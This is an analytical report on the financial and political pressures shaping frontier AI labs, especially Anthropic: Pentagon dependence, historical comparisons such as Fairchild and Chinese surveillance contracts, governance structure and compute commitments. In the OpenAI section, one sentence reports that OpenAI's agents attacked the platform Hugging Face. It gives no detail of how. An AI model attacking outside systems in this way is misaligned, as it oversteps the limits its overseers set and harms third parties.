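The effect of refusing is also hard to measure because no one can observe how Anthropic would have done if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", but it has different models and a much larger consumer business, so a gap between the two companies' growth could have many causes. If Anthropic had accepted, it might have kept its government sales but lost researchers who had joined because of its limits on how its models are used. The evidence supports the narrower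 claim that a fast-growing company that had just raised $30 billion could refuse, lose the Pentagon's business and keep growing while the courts restrained the government.

### Palantir and SpaceX

Palantir could not refuse on those terms. Governments supply 53.7% of its revenue, and the US government alone paid it $1.855 billion in 2025, or 41% of its reported $4.475 billion. If Washington withdrew, Palantir would lose that revenue before any private customer reacted. Its commercial business is growing quickly but could not fill the gap in a year.

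The Army also depends on Palantir to some extent. It has combined so many of its contracts with the company that it would struggle to replace the software quickly. That gives Palantir a strong position in an argument over price or technical control. Its position would be weaker if it wanted to forbid a use that the department considers essential, because the department would then have a reason to pay for a replacement, even a slow one.

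SpaceX started out dependent on the state and became less so. Its first three rocket launches failed between 2006 and 2008, when NASA was already funding it to develop cargo transport. The fourth launch reached orbit in September 2008. That December, when the company had almost run out of money, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for cargo flights to the International Space Station. Elon Musk, its founder, has credited NASA with saving the company. SpaceX would probably not have survived if it had declined government work on principle, because few private customers would have paid in advance for a rocket that had failed three times out of four.

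In June 2025 Musk expected SpaceX to bring in about $15.5 billion in revenue that year, including about $1.1 billion, or 7%, from NASA. Military and intelligence customers add to the government's share. Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, had become its main business. Even so, the company warned in its prospectus that worsening relations with US agencies could materially harm its ability to keep existing business and win more, according to Mint. SpaceX depends on the government more than its revenue suggests, because it also needs government licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies.

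SpaceX has already had a brief quarrel of this kind. When Musk fell out with President Trump in June 2025, Trump suggested cancelling his companies' contracts, and Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, the only American craft regularly carrying crews to the space station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, and the government kept buying from SpaceX. SpaceX and the government could not easily replace each other, which protected SpaceX better than getting only a small share of its revenue from the government protected Anthropic.

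### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft don't publish a government share of revenue comparable to Anthropic's. OpenAI has disclosed the ceiling on its Pentagon award but not its total public-sector revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports its cloud business as a whole without separating public customers, and Microsoft's reporting divisions don't separate them either.

Accounting rules still give a rough upper limit on Microsoft's direct federal sales. A listed American company must disclose any customer that brings in 10% or more of its revenue, and it must count the whole federal government as one customer. Microsoft reported no such customer for its 2025 fiscal year, when its revenue was $281.7 billion, so its direct federal sales were below about $28 billion. That could still be several times Anthropic's entire revenue that year. Microsoft also sells through resellers,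 and those sales may not count towards the 10% threshold.

Revenue is a poor measure of how much governments use these companies' models. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to federal agencies for $1, and Google asked 47 cents per agency. Anthropic earned so little from government partly because it was almost giving the product away in the hope of larger sales later.

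OpenAI could probably have afforded to refuse. Many of its customers are individuals who pay for ChatGPT, and a ban aimed at military contractors would hardly affect them. OpenAI seems to have accepted the Pentagon's phrase more for reasons of strategy or principle than out of financial need.

Google could also bear the loss of its Pentagon AI work, but the Justice Department has won antitrust rulings against it over search and advertising technology, and an administration could put more pressure on Google through those cases than by cancelling a contract. Microsoft has the most government revenue to lose of the three, but probably also the most protection, since agencies run on Windows, Office and its cloud services and couldn't remove them in six months. It could plausibly refuse one use of one AI model, but the government might extend the dispute beyond that product, as it did with Anthropic.

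The firms least able to refuse are much smaller than any of these. The trade associations that supported Anthropic in court told the judge that their members had to re-engineer their government products to keep Pentagon contracts.

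## What government customers did to earlier technology companies and researchers

Small contractors had to re-engineer their products after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because they couldn't afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. American technology companies and scientists have dealt with such customers since the Second World War. Historians and economists have studied whether government money helped the people who took it, what it led them to work on, and how hard it was to do without.

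### Fairchild Semiconductor's military sales

In 1957 eight scientists and engineers left the laboratory of William Shockley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the transistor, and founded Fairchild Semiconductor in California. They raised $1.38 million from Fairchild Camera & Instrument, an East Coast company, according to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*. Fairchild Camera had made aerial cameras for the military, so some of this private money had probably come from the government. The physicist Robert Noyce, one of the eight, ran the firm from 1959. He and Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments share the credit for inventing the integrated circuit, which combines transistors and other circuit parts on one piece of silicon.

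Fairchild sold chips to the military but paid for nearly all its own research. The best-known figure comes from Robert Noyce, who told Wolff (1975, *Robert N. Noyce*) that no military group had ever paid for more than 4% of the laboratory's research and development, mostly for special studies. He was speaking from memory more than a decade later, and he could have meant 4% from each group or 4% altogether.

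*Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968* (2001) quotes a progress report from January 1963 that gives a similar figure. In it, Gordon Moore, who ran the laboratory, put government contracts at "only about 5% of our total laboratory effort" for 1962. Moore was measuring effort, not spending, and included non-military government work, so the two figures needn't match exactly. A few per cent seems right for 1962. Neither man describes a formal cap, though Noyce, Moore and the manufacturing chief, Charlie Sporck, all recalled that the firm disliked direct government contracts.

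Fairchild took hardly any government research money, but the US government was at first the only buyer of its newest product, the integrated circuit. The government bought every integrated circuit produced in 1962, 72% of them in 1965 and 37% in 1968. According to Noyce, Fairchild's first integrated circuits went into the guidance computer for the Apollo spacecraft.

The distinction still matters because a company that sells chips decides how to use the profit. Suppose the Air Force buys 10,000 chips at $100 each, and they cost $60 each to make. The company can spend the $400,000 profit on developing a cheaper chip for commercial computers. A research contract for $400,000 brings in the same amount, but the company's engineers have to spend it on the Air Force's problem and meet the Air Force's deadline. The factory can make chips for someone else if the Air Force stops buying them, but if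 the Air Force cancels the research contract, the company may be left with unfinished research that no other customer needs.

Noyce described the military market as a step toward the commercial one. Early integrated circuits were too expensive for televisions or ordinary computers, but the military would pay almost any price to make its equipment smaller and lighter. Fairchild used those high prices to support its commercial products while it worked to bring down the cost. It eventually sold integrated circuits for less than the separate components they replaced. By about 1963, Noyce recalled, it was selling them for a dollar each.

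Fairchild also turned down a large military job. When the Air Force decided to build the Minuteman II missile with integrated circuits, Fairchild considered the programme but made no serious bid, because it thought the deadline was impossible and the designs called for unproven technology. Texas Instruments took the contract. By Noyce's account, the work occupied that company's entire capacity for a couple of years and left the commercial market open to Fairchild, though he was talking about a competitor and had reason to tell the story this way. He didn't claim to have refused on principle. He mentioned no penalty for staying out, and the Air Force had another supplier.

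Customers who buy finished products can still change how a company works. Autonetics, a military contractor, required Fairchild to document its manufacturing processes and build special production lines for highly reliable parts. These changes probably helped Fairchild's commercial business too. Moore wrote that government contracts had given the laboratory "invaluable experience", and Harry Sello, another early employee, recalled choosing government projects that would also advance the commercial product.

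Fairchild was unusual among its neighbours. According to *Military Contracting in Silicon Valley*, historians have found that many firms in the region were highly dependent on Pentagon contracts. Fairchild was also lucky that commercial demand for integrated circuits arrived within a few years. If computer makers had stayed with separate transistors for another decade, Fairchild would have had the same small share of government research money, but the government would have been its only customer.

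The firm lost its independence to its private investor, Fairchild Camera, which bought it outright in 1959. By 1965 *Time* magazine estimated that the firm earned 98% of its parent company's profits, but Noyce complained that the parent still treated it as just another division. *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor* attributes the firm's later decline partly to the parent's poor decisions and partly to Noyce's weaknesses as a manager. In 1968 he and Moore left to found Intel.

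### The dispute over American physics

University physicists were in a different position from Fairchild because they sold research. According to *Cold War Classroom*, a lecture for an MIT course (Kaiser, 2020), the military provided 96% of the funding for academic physics research in the United States in 1949 and 98% in 1954.

Those figures come from the historian Paul Forman, whose *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) argued that military money had redirected the field. Agencies chose which proposals to fund, and physicists learned which topics and techniques attracted support. The field as a whole moved towards instruments and methods useful to the armed forces. Forman didn't claim that generals told professors what to think. He thought physicists had kept an illusion of autonomy, since each of them could sincerely feel free while the field changed direction.

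The maser, the forerunner of the laser, is a good test of his argument. Charles Townes of Columbia University thought of it in 1951, while in Washington for a meeting of a Navy-sponsored committee on generating very short radio waves. His laboratory depended on military money, and the maser was a device the military wanted. But Townes also wanted short waves for his own research on molecules, and astronomers later used masers to detect faint signals from space.

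Daniel Kevles replied to Forman in 1990 with *Cold war and hot physics*. He agreed that defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957, and that the Korean War raised their spending permanently. But he objected to the claim that they had pulled physics off its proper course, arguing that physics has no proper course apart from what physicists choose to do. He also stressed that scientists influenced the government in turn, because civilian scientists became deeply involved in advising it on technology.

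Kevles is right that we can't measure a distortion without knowing what the undistorted field would have looked like. But Forman's main claim doesn't depend on a "true" physics. It requires only that physicists with other patrons would have studied a different mix of topics, which is very plausible when one kind of patron supplies 96% of the money. The percentages don't show how different the mix would have been. To find out, historians would have to compare American physics with a similar field or country that had less military funding.

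Researchers' dependence on military money is harder to dispute. In 1954 a physics department that refused it would have had to compete for the remaining 2%. Individuals could still refuse, as the mathematician Norbert Wiener did in 1947 when he publicly declined to share his work with missile designers. His refusal did not change who paid for everyone else's research.

### Small firms and the US Air Force

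Economists can sometimes make a comparison that historians lack, between companies that received public money and companies that just missed it. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) does this for the Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, through which federal agencies pay small companies for research.

The Air Force traditionally specified in detail what it wanted. In one competition, it asked for a durable, electrically conductive replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. A first-stage open award was worth about $50,000 for three months of work, and a conventional one was worth $150,000 for nine. Under both approaches, companies then competed for a larger second award to build a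 prototype.

Better companies win more often, so comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading. But in each competition, evaluators scored every proposal, and the budget determined how far down the ranking the awards went. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser were therefore likely to be very similar. Economists call a comparison around such a cutoff a regression discontinuity design. Howell and her co-authors used this design to study 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award before, following them until January 2023.

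| Later outcome | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| A Pentagon contract outside SBIR | Up 11.4 percentage points | Down 8.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Venture capital investment | Up about 12 points | None |
| At least one patent | Up 8.9 points | Down, weak evidence |
| A patent drawing on an unusually wide range of earlier work | Up 7 points | None |
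| More than one further SBIR award | None | Up by about three times the average rate, weak evidence |

Only about 17% of the companies in the sample went on to win an ordinary Pentagon contract, so an open award made a big difference to a company's chances. It also helped companies raise private money, probably because they could show investors that a very large customer was interested.

The conventional awards seem to have mainly helped companies win more conventional awards. Policymakers complain of "SBIR mills", firms that live on one small research contract after another and never sell a product. About 40% of conventional applicants in 2019 had won an Air Force SBIR award in the previous three years, whereas almost none of the open applicants in 2020 had. The open competitions were only in their third year by then, so companies had had little time to become repeat winners. But the open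 awards in the main sample didn't raise a company's chance of winning again.

Open competitions attracted different companies, and perhaps better ones, since 9.7% of their applicants already had venture capital, compared with 2.3% of conventional applicants. To separate the effect of the rules from that of the applicants, Howell and her co-authors looked at 507 companies that had applied to conventional competitions before applying to an open one. Winning an open award still raised these companies' chances of a later Pentagon contract by 15.1 percentage points, but the effect on venture capital was no longer significant after controlling for age, size and technology. Among conventional competitions, those with looser topics led to more and better patents, while winning a very narrowly specified award reduced patenting.

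An open award was a third of the size of a conventional one but did more for the company, so the terms of public money mattered more than the amount. This is probably because open applicants were adapting something they already meant to sell to private customers, much as Fairchild did. The result also fits earlier work by Howell, who found that Energy Department awards, which had broader topics and more first-time winners, did help companies.

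The 11.4-point estimate has a wide range of uncertainty. The method is most reliable for companies near the cutoff, although including the others barely changed the results. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid government adviser for the project. The outcomes they measured were the Pentagon's own goals for the programme.

One of those goals is debatable as a measure of success, because a company that grows by winning a Pentagon contract also becomes a military supplier. The paper's example is Anduril, a defence start-up whose first federal contract was an open award in 2019 and which had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. These contracts didn't distort Anduril's business, because it set out to sell to the military. A company that started with a commercial product could come to depend on military contracts after the same success, but the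 study followed companies for too short a time to show whether any did.

### Defence research and private research

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) found in *The Intellectual Spoils of War* that when government-funded research in an industry or company rose by 10%, privately funded research there also rose, by 5% to 6%. Companies did not simply use public money to pay for work they would have done anyway.

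Moretti and his co-authors used two sets of data, one on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and one on individual French companies. Governments may favour industries that are already about to expand, which would make public money look more effective than it is. The researchers therefore relied on changes in defence research spending, which often follow wars and politics rather than an industry's commercial prospects. Many countries, for instance, raised this spending after the attacks of September 2001.

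The effect is a percentage, so its size in dollars depends on how much companies and the government already spend. If companies in an industry spend $1 billion on research and the government spends $200 million, an extra $20 million from the government would lead companies to spend another $50 million to $60 million. If the government also spends $1 billion, it would have to add $100 million to get the same increase.

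The estimate changed slightly as the authors revised the paper. ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank that favours public support for technology, reported 4.3% from the November 2019 version. Either figure would be a substantial effect, and the authors found that the extra private research made industries more productive.

They also found that public research spending in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. A company that declines government research contracts may therefore still get some of the benefit when others accept them, perhaps by learning from the results or by having to keep up with competitors.

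Forman's question remains open, though, because the study measured how much companies spent and how productive industries became. An industry could increase both while working mostly on problems that interested the military.

### What Chinese police contracts gave AI companies

Government contracts can also give companies access to data. Facial recognition software learns from large numbers of images, and China's police forces have more surveillance video than any private customer could offer. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) asked whether companies that worked for the police could use this data to develop commercial products.

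Any government contract might help a company by bringing in cash or improving its reputation. To isolate the effect of access to police video, researchers estimated how much video each police agency could collect and separated data-rich contracts from data-scarce ones. They then used a method called triple differences, which compares a company's software output before and after it gets a contract and checks whether output rises more when the agency has more video. If contracts helped only through money or reputation, the amount of video shouldn't matter. They found that companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than companies with data-scarce ones.

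In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, conference slides discussing the study, Bombardini (2021) credits the researchers as the first to show that government purchases of AI software had important effects on commercial AI. She compares it with work by Ferraz, Finan and Szerman, who found that Brazilian companies grew faster after winning government contracts. The Chinese study goes further by identifying what the companies gained besides sales.

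The comparison is imperfect because police agencies with many cameras are likely to be in richer, more heavily policed cities, where a company might also find more private customers. The number of software products also doesn't measure their quality or the harm to the people in the police video. In a summary on VoxChina, the authors acknowledge that the state's interest in surveillance fits well with promoting AI innovation, but that the result may be less privacy.

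In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched government purchases to local unrest to study why Chinese authorities were buying facial recognition AI. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest, local authorities bought more of the technology, and areas that had bought more of it then had less unrest.

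The companies that won the contracts gained too. According to SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a Stanford University brief on the 2021 version of the paper, these politically motivated purchases led to new software for both government and commercial customers. The paper calls the cycle an "AI-tocracy" because the technology helps the regime stay in control and its purchases help the industry advance.

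The claim that the technology reduced unrest is the weakest part of the argument. An area that buys facial recognition software after a protest may also hire more police or make concessions to the protesters, and either could reduce unrest. The count of unrest comes from a database that draws on news reports, and in a heavily censored country a fall in reported protests may partly reflect less reporting. The claim that unrest led to the purchases is easier to believe, because the contracts are documented and the purchases came after the unrest.

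Nobody had to threaten these companies. Forman's physicists could at least say that most of their work had peaceful uses, but the Chinese companies were selling technology for identifying protesters, and this work also improved their other products. The Chinese evidence suggests that a company willing to help with mass domestic surveillance could gain a commercial advantage over one that refuses, at least in a field where the government's data are hard to get elsewhere.

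### How far the evidence reaches frontier AI companies

The benefits that economists found are mostly too small to matter to a company training the largest models. The average open applicant in the Air Force study had 18 employees, and a $50,000 award can help a company that size win over an investor by showing demand for its product. Investors kept backing Anthropic throughout its dispute with the Pentagon, so it doesn't need an Air Force award to attract them.

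The percentages from Moretti and his co-authors don't transfer well to AI either. Suppose companies spend $100 billion of their own money on AI research and the government spends $2 billion. Taken literally, the estimate would mean an extra $200 million of public money would bring in another $5 billion to $6 billion from companies. That is hard to believe when those companies are already spending as fast as they can get chips and power.

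Government data could matter more, because agencies have medical, tax and intelligence records that no company can buy. But general-purpose language models learn mostly from text that their developers can get elsewhere, unlike facial recognition systems, which need exactly the data that police cameras produce. US agencies also seem less willing than Chinese police forces to let suppliers benefit from their data. The "eyes off" rules in GSA's March draft clause are an example.

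Frontier developers also depend far less on government money than American physics did in the 1950s. A department that got nearly all its research money from the military could not realistically refuse its requests, but a lab with as little government revenue as Anthropic can. An agency that wanted to change such a lab's research would have to use something other than the size of its payments, as the Pentagon did with its supply chain designation. None of these studies examines that kind of pressure. Fairchild lost only the work when it stayed out of Minuteman II, but in 2026 the Pentagon did not simply go to another supplier.

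Of these earlier companies, Fairchild most resembles an AI lab that sells an agency the same model it sells to banks. Fairchild sold a general-purpose product to the military, paid for its own research and put the profits into its commercial business. The Air Force evidence suggests that this approach is also better for the company. A contract to build something for one agency is closer to the conventional awards. Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon agreement was partly of this kind because it was for prototypes, although Anthropic already had a commercial model to adapt.

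The comparison does not hold after the sale, when an AI developer goes on updating its model and may want to limit what customers do with it. Fairchild had no usage policy for its chips and no say over them once they were inside a missile. The economists counted patents, contracts and investment, but none of them checked whether suppliers gave up rules about how customers could use their products. The nearest evidence is still Pfeffer and Salancik's older work on managers' willingness to please the government.

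A company's dependence on government customers can also change quickly without any decision by the company. The government's share of the integrated circuit market fell from 100% to 37% in six years because commercial customers arrived. The reverse could happen in AI if private demand disappointed investors while military budgets kept growing. Government work could then become a large part of a lab's revenue even if the lab signed no additional government contracts.

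## How investors and compute suppliers constrain an AI company

A lab that turned down government customers would still need outside money. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, it received about $91.6 billion from the public offering, on top of $26.0 billion from strategic investors. The argument for relying on private money is that investors mostly want a return and don't care how an army uses a model. They also can't restrict a company's exports or exclude it from federal systems. But investors and suppliers can still pressure a company, usually to build and sell faster. That pressure could matter more to a safety-minded lab than a dispute over one customer's contract.

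### Votes and board seats

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Investors with most of the votes can therefore replace managers who put safety ahead of sales. Large investors in private companies also often negotiate a board seat, as the venture firm Spark Capital did when it led an Anthropic funding round in 2023.

Anthropic has separated votes from ownership with five classes of shares, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

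| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of votes on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
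| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic's seven founders each have one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can decide how to cast its 50.1% of the company's votes. Together they also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some options, or roughly an eighth of the shares outstanding. Founders usually lose voting power when their company sells new shares, but UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that these votes can't be diluted. So Anthropic could raise another $100 billion without weakening the founders' control, and nobody could buy the company against their wishes by winning a shareholder vote.

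The Long-Term Benefit Trust checks both the founders and the investors. It has five trustees who own no Anthropic stock, and it chooses four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) said that the trust's power over the board would phase in over time and as the company raised more money. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors held most of the seats. Kingston, a business ethics professor who followed the question on an online forum, later answered "Kinda" when he asked whether the trust really elected a majority.

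Part of the reason for doubt is that the trust cannot fill a majority of Anthropic's seven board seats by itself. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee.

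Suppose the trustees believed the founders were about to release a dangerous model. They couldn't dismiss the chief executive themselves, but they could replace three directors with people who would vote to do it, and would then need a fourth vote. If the seventh director sided with the founders, the trustees would need the founders' committee to agree to a replacement.

Investors are in a much weaker position. If they wanted to remove the chief executive for delaying a profitable model, the founders could outvote them on three board seats, and investors have no vote on the other four. The structure therefore does more to protect Anthropic from its investors than to protect the public from its founders. DT Next's *Corporate experiment* quotes Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, as saying that the changes before the listing had "watered down" the trust's authority, though he didn't think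 they fundamentally altered how the company is governed.

Others may also be able to override the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could disable it. Anthropic had described a similar power in 2023 as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. After reading the public prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. That would take the power from outside investors, but employees have financial interests too, since much of their pay is in shares. Some employees want the company to train new models more slowly, though, so they wouldn't necessarily vote for growth.

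Public benefit status protects directors from shareholder lawsuits more than from shareholder votes. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* uses Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter as an example. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because it was far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests and refuse such an offer.

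Anthropic's status as a Delaware public benefit corporation allows its board to put its mission ahead of revenue but does little to compel it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the board's duty to balance profit against the public benefit, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by an AI model cannot sue under this rule. Judges also generally defer to directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, so a board could put revenue first for years on the grounds that a richer Anthropic does more good.

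### The next round and OpenAI's restructuring

Investors without votes can still decline to invest again. The best example is OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole organization and had no duty to shareholders. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that the board took him back five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, so the directors risked controlling a company with no staff.

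Funders then wrote their demands into the financing terms. Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round could ask for their money back if the company didn't restructure within two years. The Japanese group SoftBank could cut its 2025 investment by $10 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of that year. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) noted that much of OpenAI's valuation depended on the restructuring, which it called a "real threat" to the company.

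OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got a stake of about 26%, and Microsoft got about 27%. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. The attorneys general also won a condition that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee that answers to the foundation can halt a model's release.

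OpenAI's investors got uncapped returns but not full control, largely because of state officials. Government power protected the lab's mission from private money in this case, but the protection may not be permanent. One critic told Fortune that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement should its structure hurt the company's share price. Altman has since postponed the listing, probably until 2027 (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026), after OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face.

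Anthropic adopted its trust when it was much smaller and hasn't had to restructure to satisfy a funder. It also needs the next round less than OpenAI did, since it had $131.8 billion at the end of September, before its listing. But it warned in its prospectus that it might need more financing "sooner than expected", according to Kahawatungu. The reason is its spending on computing power.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders

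A draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September listed at least $518 billion of planned spending with six partners over a decade. The terms below come from the Reuters story, which CNA published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic get out? | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1 billion, to July 2033 | Must pay whether or not it uses the capacity | Shareholder, customer, distributor, rival |
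| Amazon | $110 billion, to April 2036 | Must pay whether or not it uses the capacity | Shareholder, customer, distributor, rival |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion, to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract and doesn't fix it | Shareholder, customer, distributor, rival |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Only after a default | Shareholder |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $84.5 billion, to 2029 | Mostly, on 90 days' notice | Rival |
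| AMD | Over $20 billion expected | Not stated | Shareholder |

The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom agreements make up about 80% of the total, which matches the share Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

A strategic investor constrains an AI company more as a supplier than as a shareholder. Google's Class N shares don't let it vote on Anthropic's directors, but Google can still raise its prices when a contract ends, or keep its newest chips for its own Gemini models when both companies want more. Anthropic warned investors that the incentives of strategic investors that also supply it "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that its business could suffer if a supplier curtailed, repriced or ended its access to computing power.

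SpaceXAI has the simplest way to cut off Anthropic's compute. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports, from SpaceX's prospectus, that either side can cancel their compute agreement on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI, a rival developer, could therefore take back a large block of capacity in about three months. SpaceX also depends on the government, so an administration that wanted to hurt Anthropic might pressure SpaceX to cancel. There's no public evidence that anyone has tried.

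Some suppliers invest in AI companies on the understanding that the companies will spend the money with them. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia planned to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic after it committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Investor.bg, a Bulgarian financial news site. Anthropic's commitment was at least twice the planned investment, and all of it was to Microsoft. *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by Augment, which holds a position in Anthropic, puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, part of which Amazon pays only as Anthropic reaches agreed milestones. An investor that pays in stages can influence a company's priorities without a vote, because the company wants the next instalment.

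The suppliers also have a lot to lose. Amazon and Google each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, according to The Tech Portal, and a supplier that crippled Anthropic would wipe out much of that value. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of the debt behind chips that Anthropic leases. Anthropic also runs its models on four families of chips and sells access to the models through all three of the largest cloud services. These arrangements make it unlikely that any of the big cloud companies would suddenly cut Anthropic off. They probably don't help Anthropic much in ordinary disputes over prices or priority, where neither side would end the relationship.

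### What $895 billion of commitments does to a decision to slow down

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because they count different things. Anthropic redacted the total in the public prospectus of 26 October. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that the press estimate of $807 billion mixed firm commitments with possible spending. The Tech Portal reports that the amended version of 2 November gave about $895.4 billion of committed purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months.

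At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would take in about $67.8 billion in a year, slightly less than the next year's commitments, even before it pays any staff. Adding the proceeds of the listing to its September cash gives about $249 billion, so it can pay. But about $646 billion of the commitments would remain, and that money has to come from future customers or investors.

Fixed payments for computing power make it more expensive for an AI company to delay a model for safety reasons. Suppose Anthropic did so and a fifth of its revenue went to competitors. It would lose about $13.6 billion a year while its $69.8 billion computing bill stayed the same. If it rented all its computing power by the month, it could reduce the bill as revenue fell. Its cash could cover a loss of that size for several years, so the commitments don't force it to release the model today. The pressure should grow,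 though. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals will average $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything.

The cost of slowing down depends on whether Anthropic pauses training or delays a release. It spent at most 27% of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and customers wanted more than it could supply. If it stopped training its next model for three months, it could sell some of the idle capacity, and its revenue might rise for a while. It would suffer later if competitors finished better models in the meantime. Delaying the release of a finished model is worse for its finances, because Anthropic has already paid for the training and gets no sales from the model during the delay.

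The commitments to compute suppliers also reduce the value of turning away private investors. A lab that refused all outside equity from now on would still owe its suppliers these sums, and it would need to sell its models as fast as it could to pay them.

### Quarterly results

A listed company reports its results every three months, and shareholders can sell the same day. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes a scenario in which OpenAI releases a stronger model and analysts conclude that Anthropic is too slow and too safe, even if Anthropic was right to wait.

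Those analysts can't remove the founders, but a low share price would still hurt the company. To raise $50 billion at a valuation of $1.1 trillion, it would have to give new investors about 4% of its shares. If the valuation halved, the company would have to give them about 8%. Employees who count on their shares to buy a house would also have a reason to leave for a competitor, and a lab can't do careful safety work without them.

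Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the company warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had proposed, and the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, took many calls from investment managers before the sale and told DT Next that few asked about governance.

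This may mean investors accept the structure, or they don't expect it ever to cost them anything. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic hasn't yet made an expensive safety decision as a listed company.

Listing also helps an AI company stay independent. Anthropic can now raise money from thousands of funds and individuals that don't supply its chips, which reduces its reliance on Google and Amazon, as SAN points out. Public shareholders are less patient than strategic investors, but they don't build competing models.

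### States among the shareholders

Anthropic now has sovereign investors, but it was once warier of state money. In 2024 it reportedly ruled out selling shares to Saudi Arabia on national security grounds. In July 2025, Amodei told staff in a memo that Wired obtained that the company would seek investment from Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it, but he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that it would be very hard to stay at the frontier of AI without that money.

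Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Gulf investment in the company to be purely financial and give investors no power over it. He continued to oppose building large AI data centres in the Gulf, since a state that controls the hardware could use it for its own ends. The distinction is sensible because shares don't give a fund access to the model, but a fund still has influence over a company that hopes for more of its money. Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025, and GIC of Singapore and Abu Dhabi's MGX were among the leaders of the $30 billion round in February 2026.

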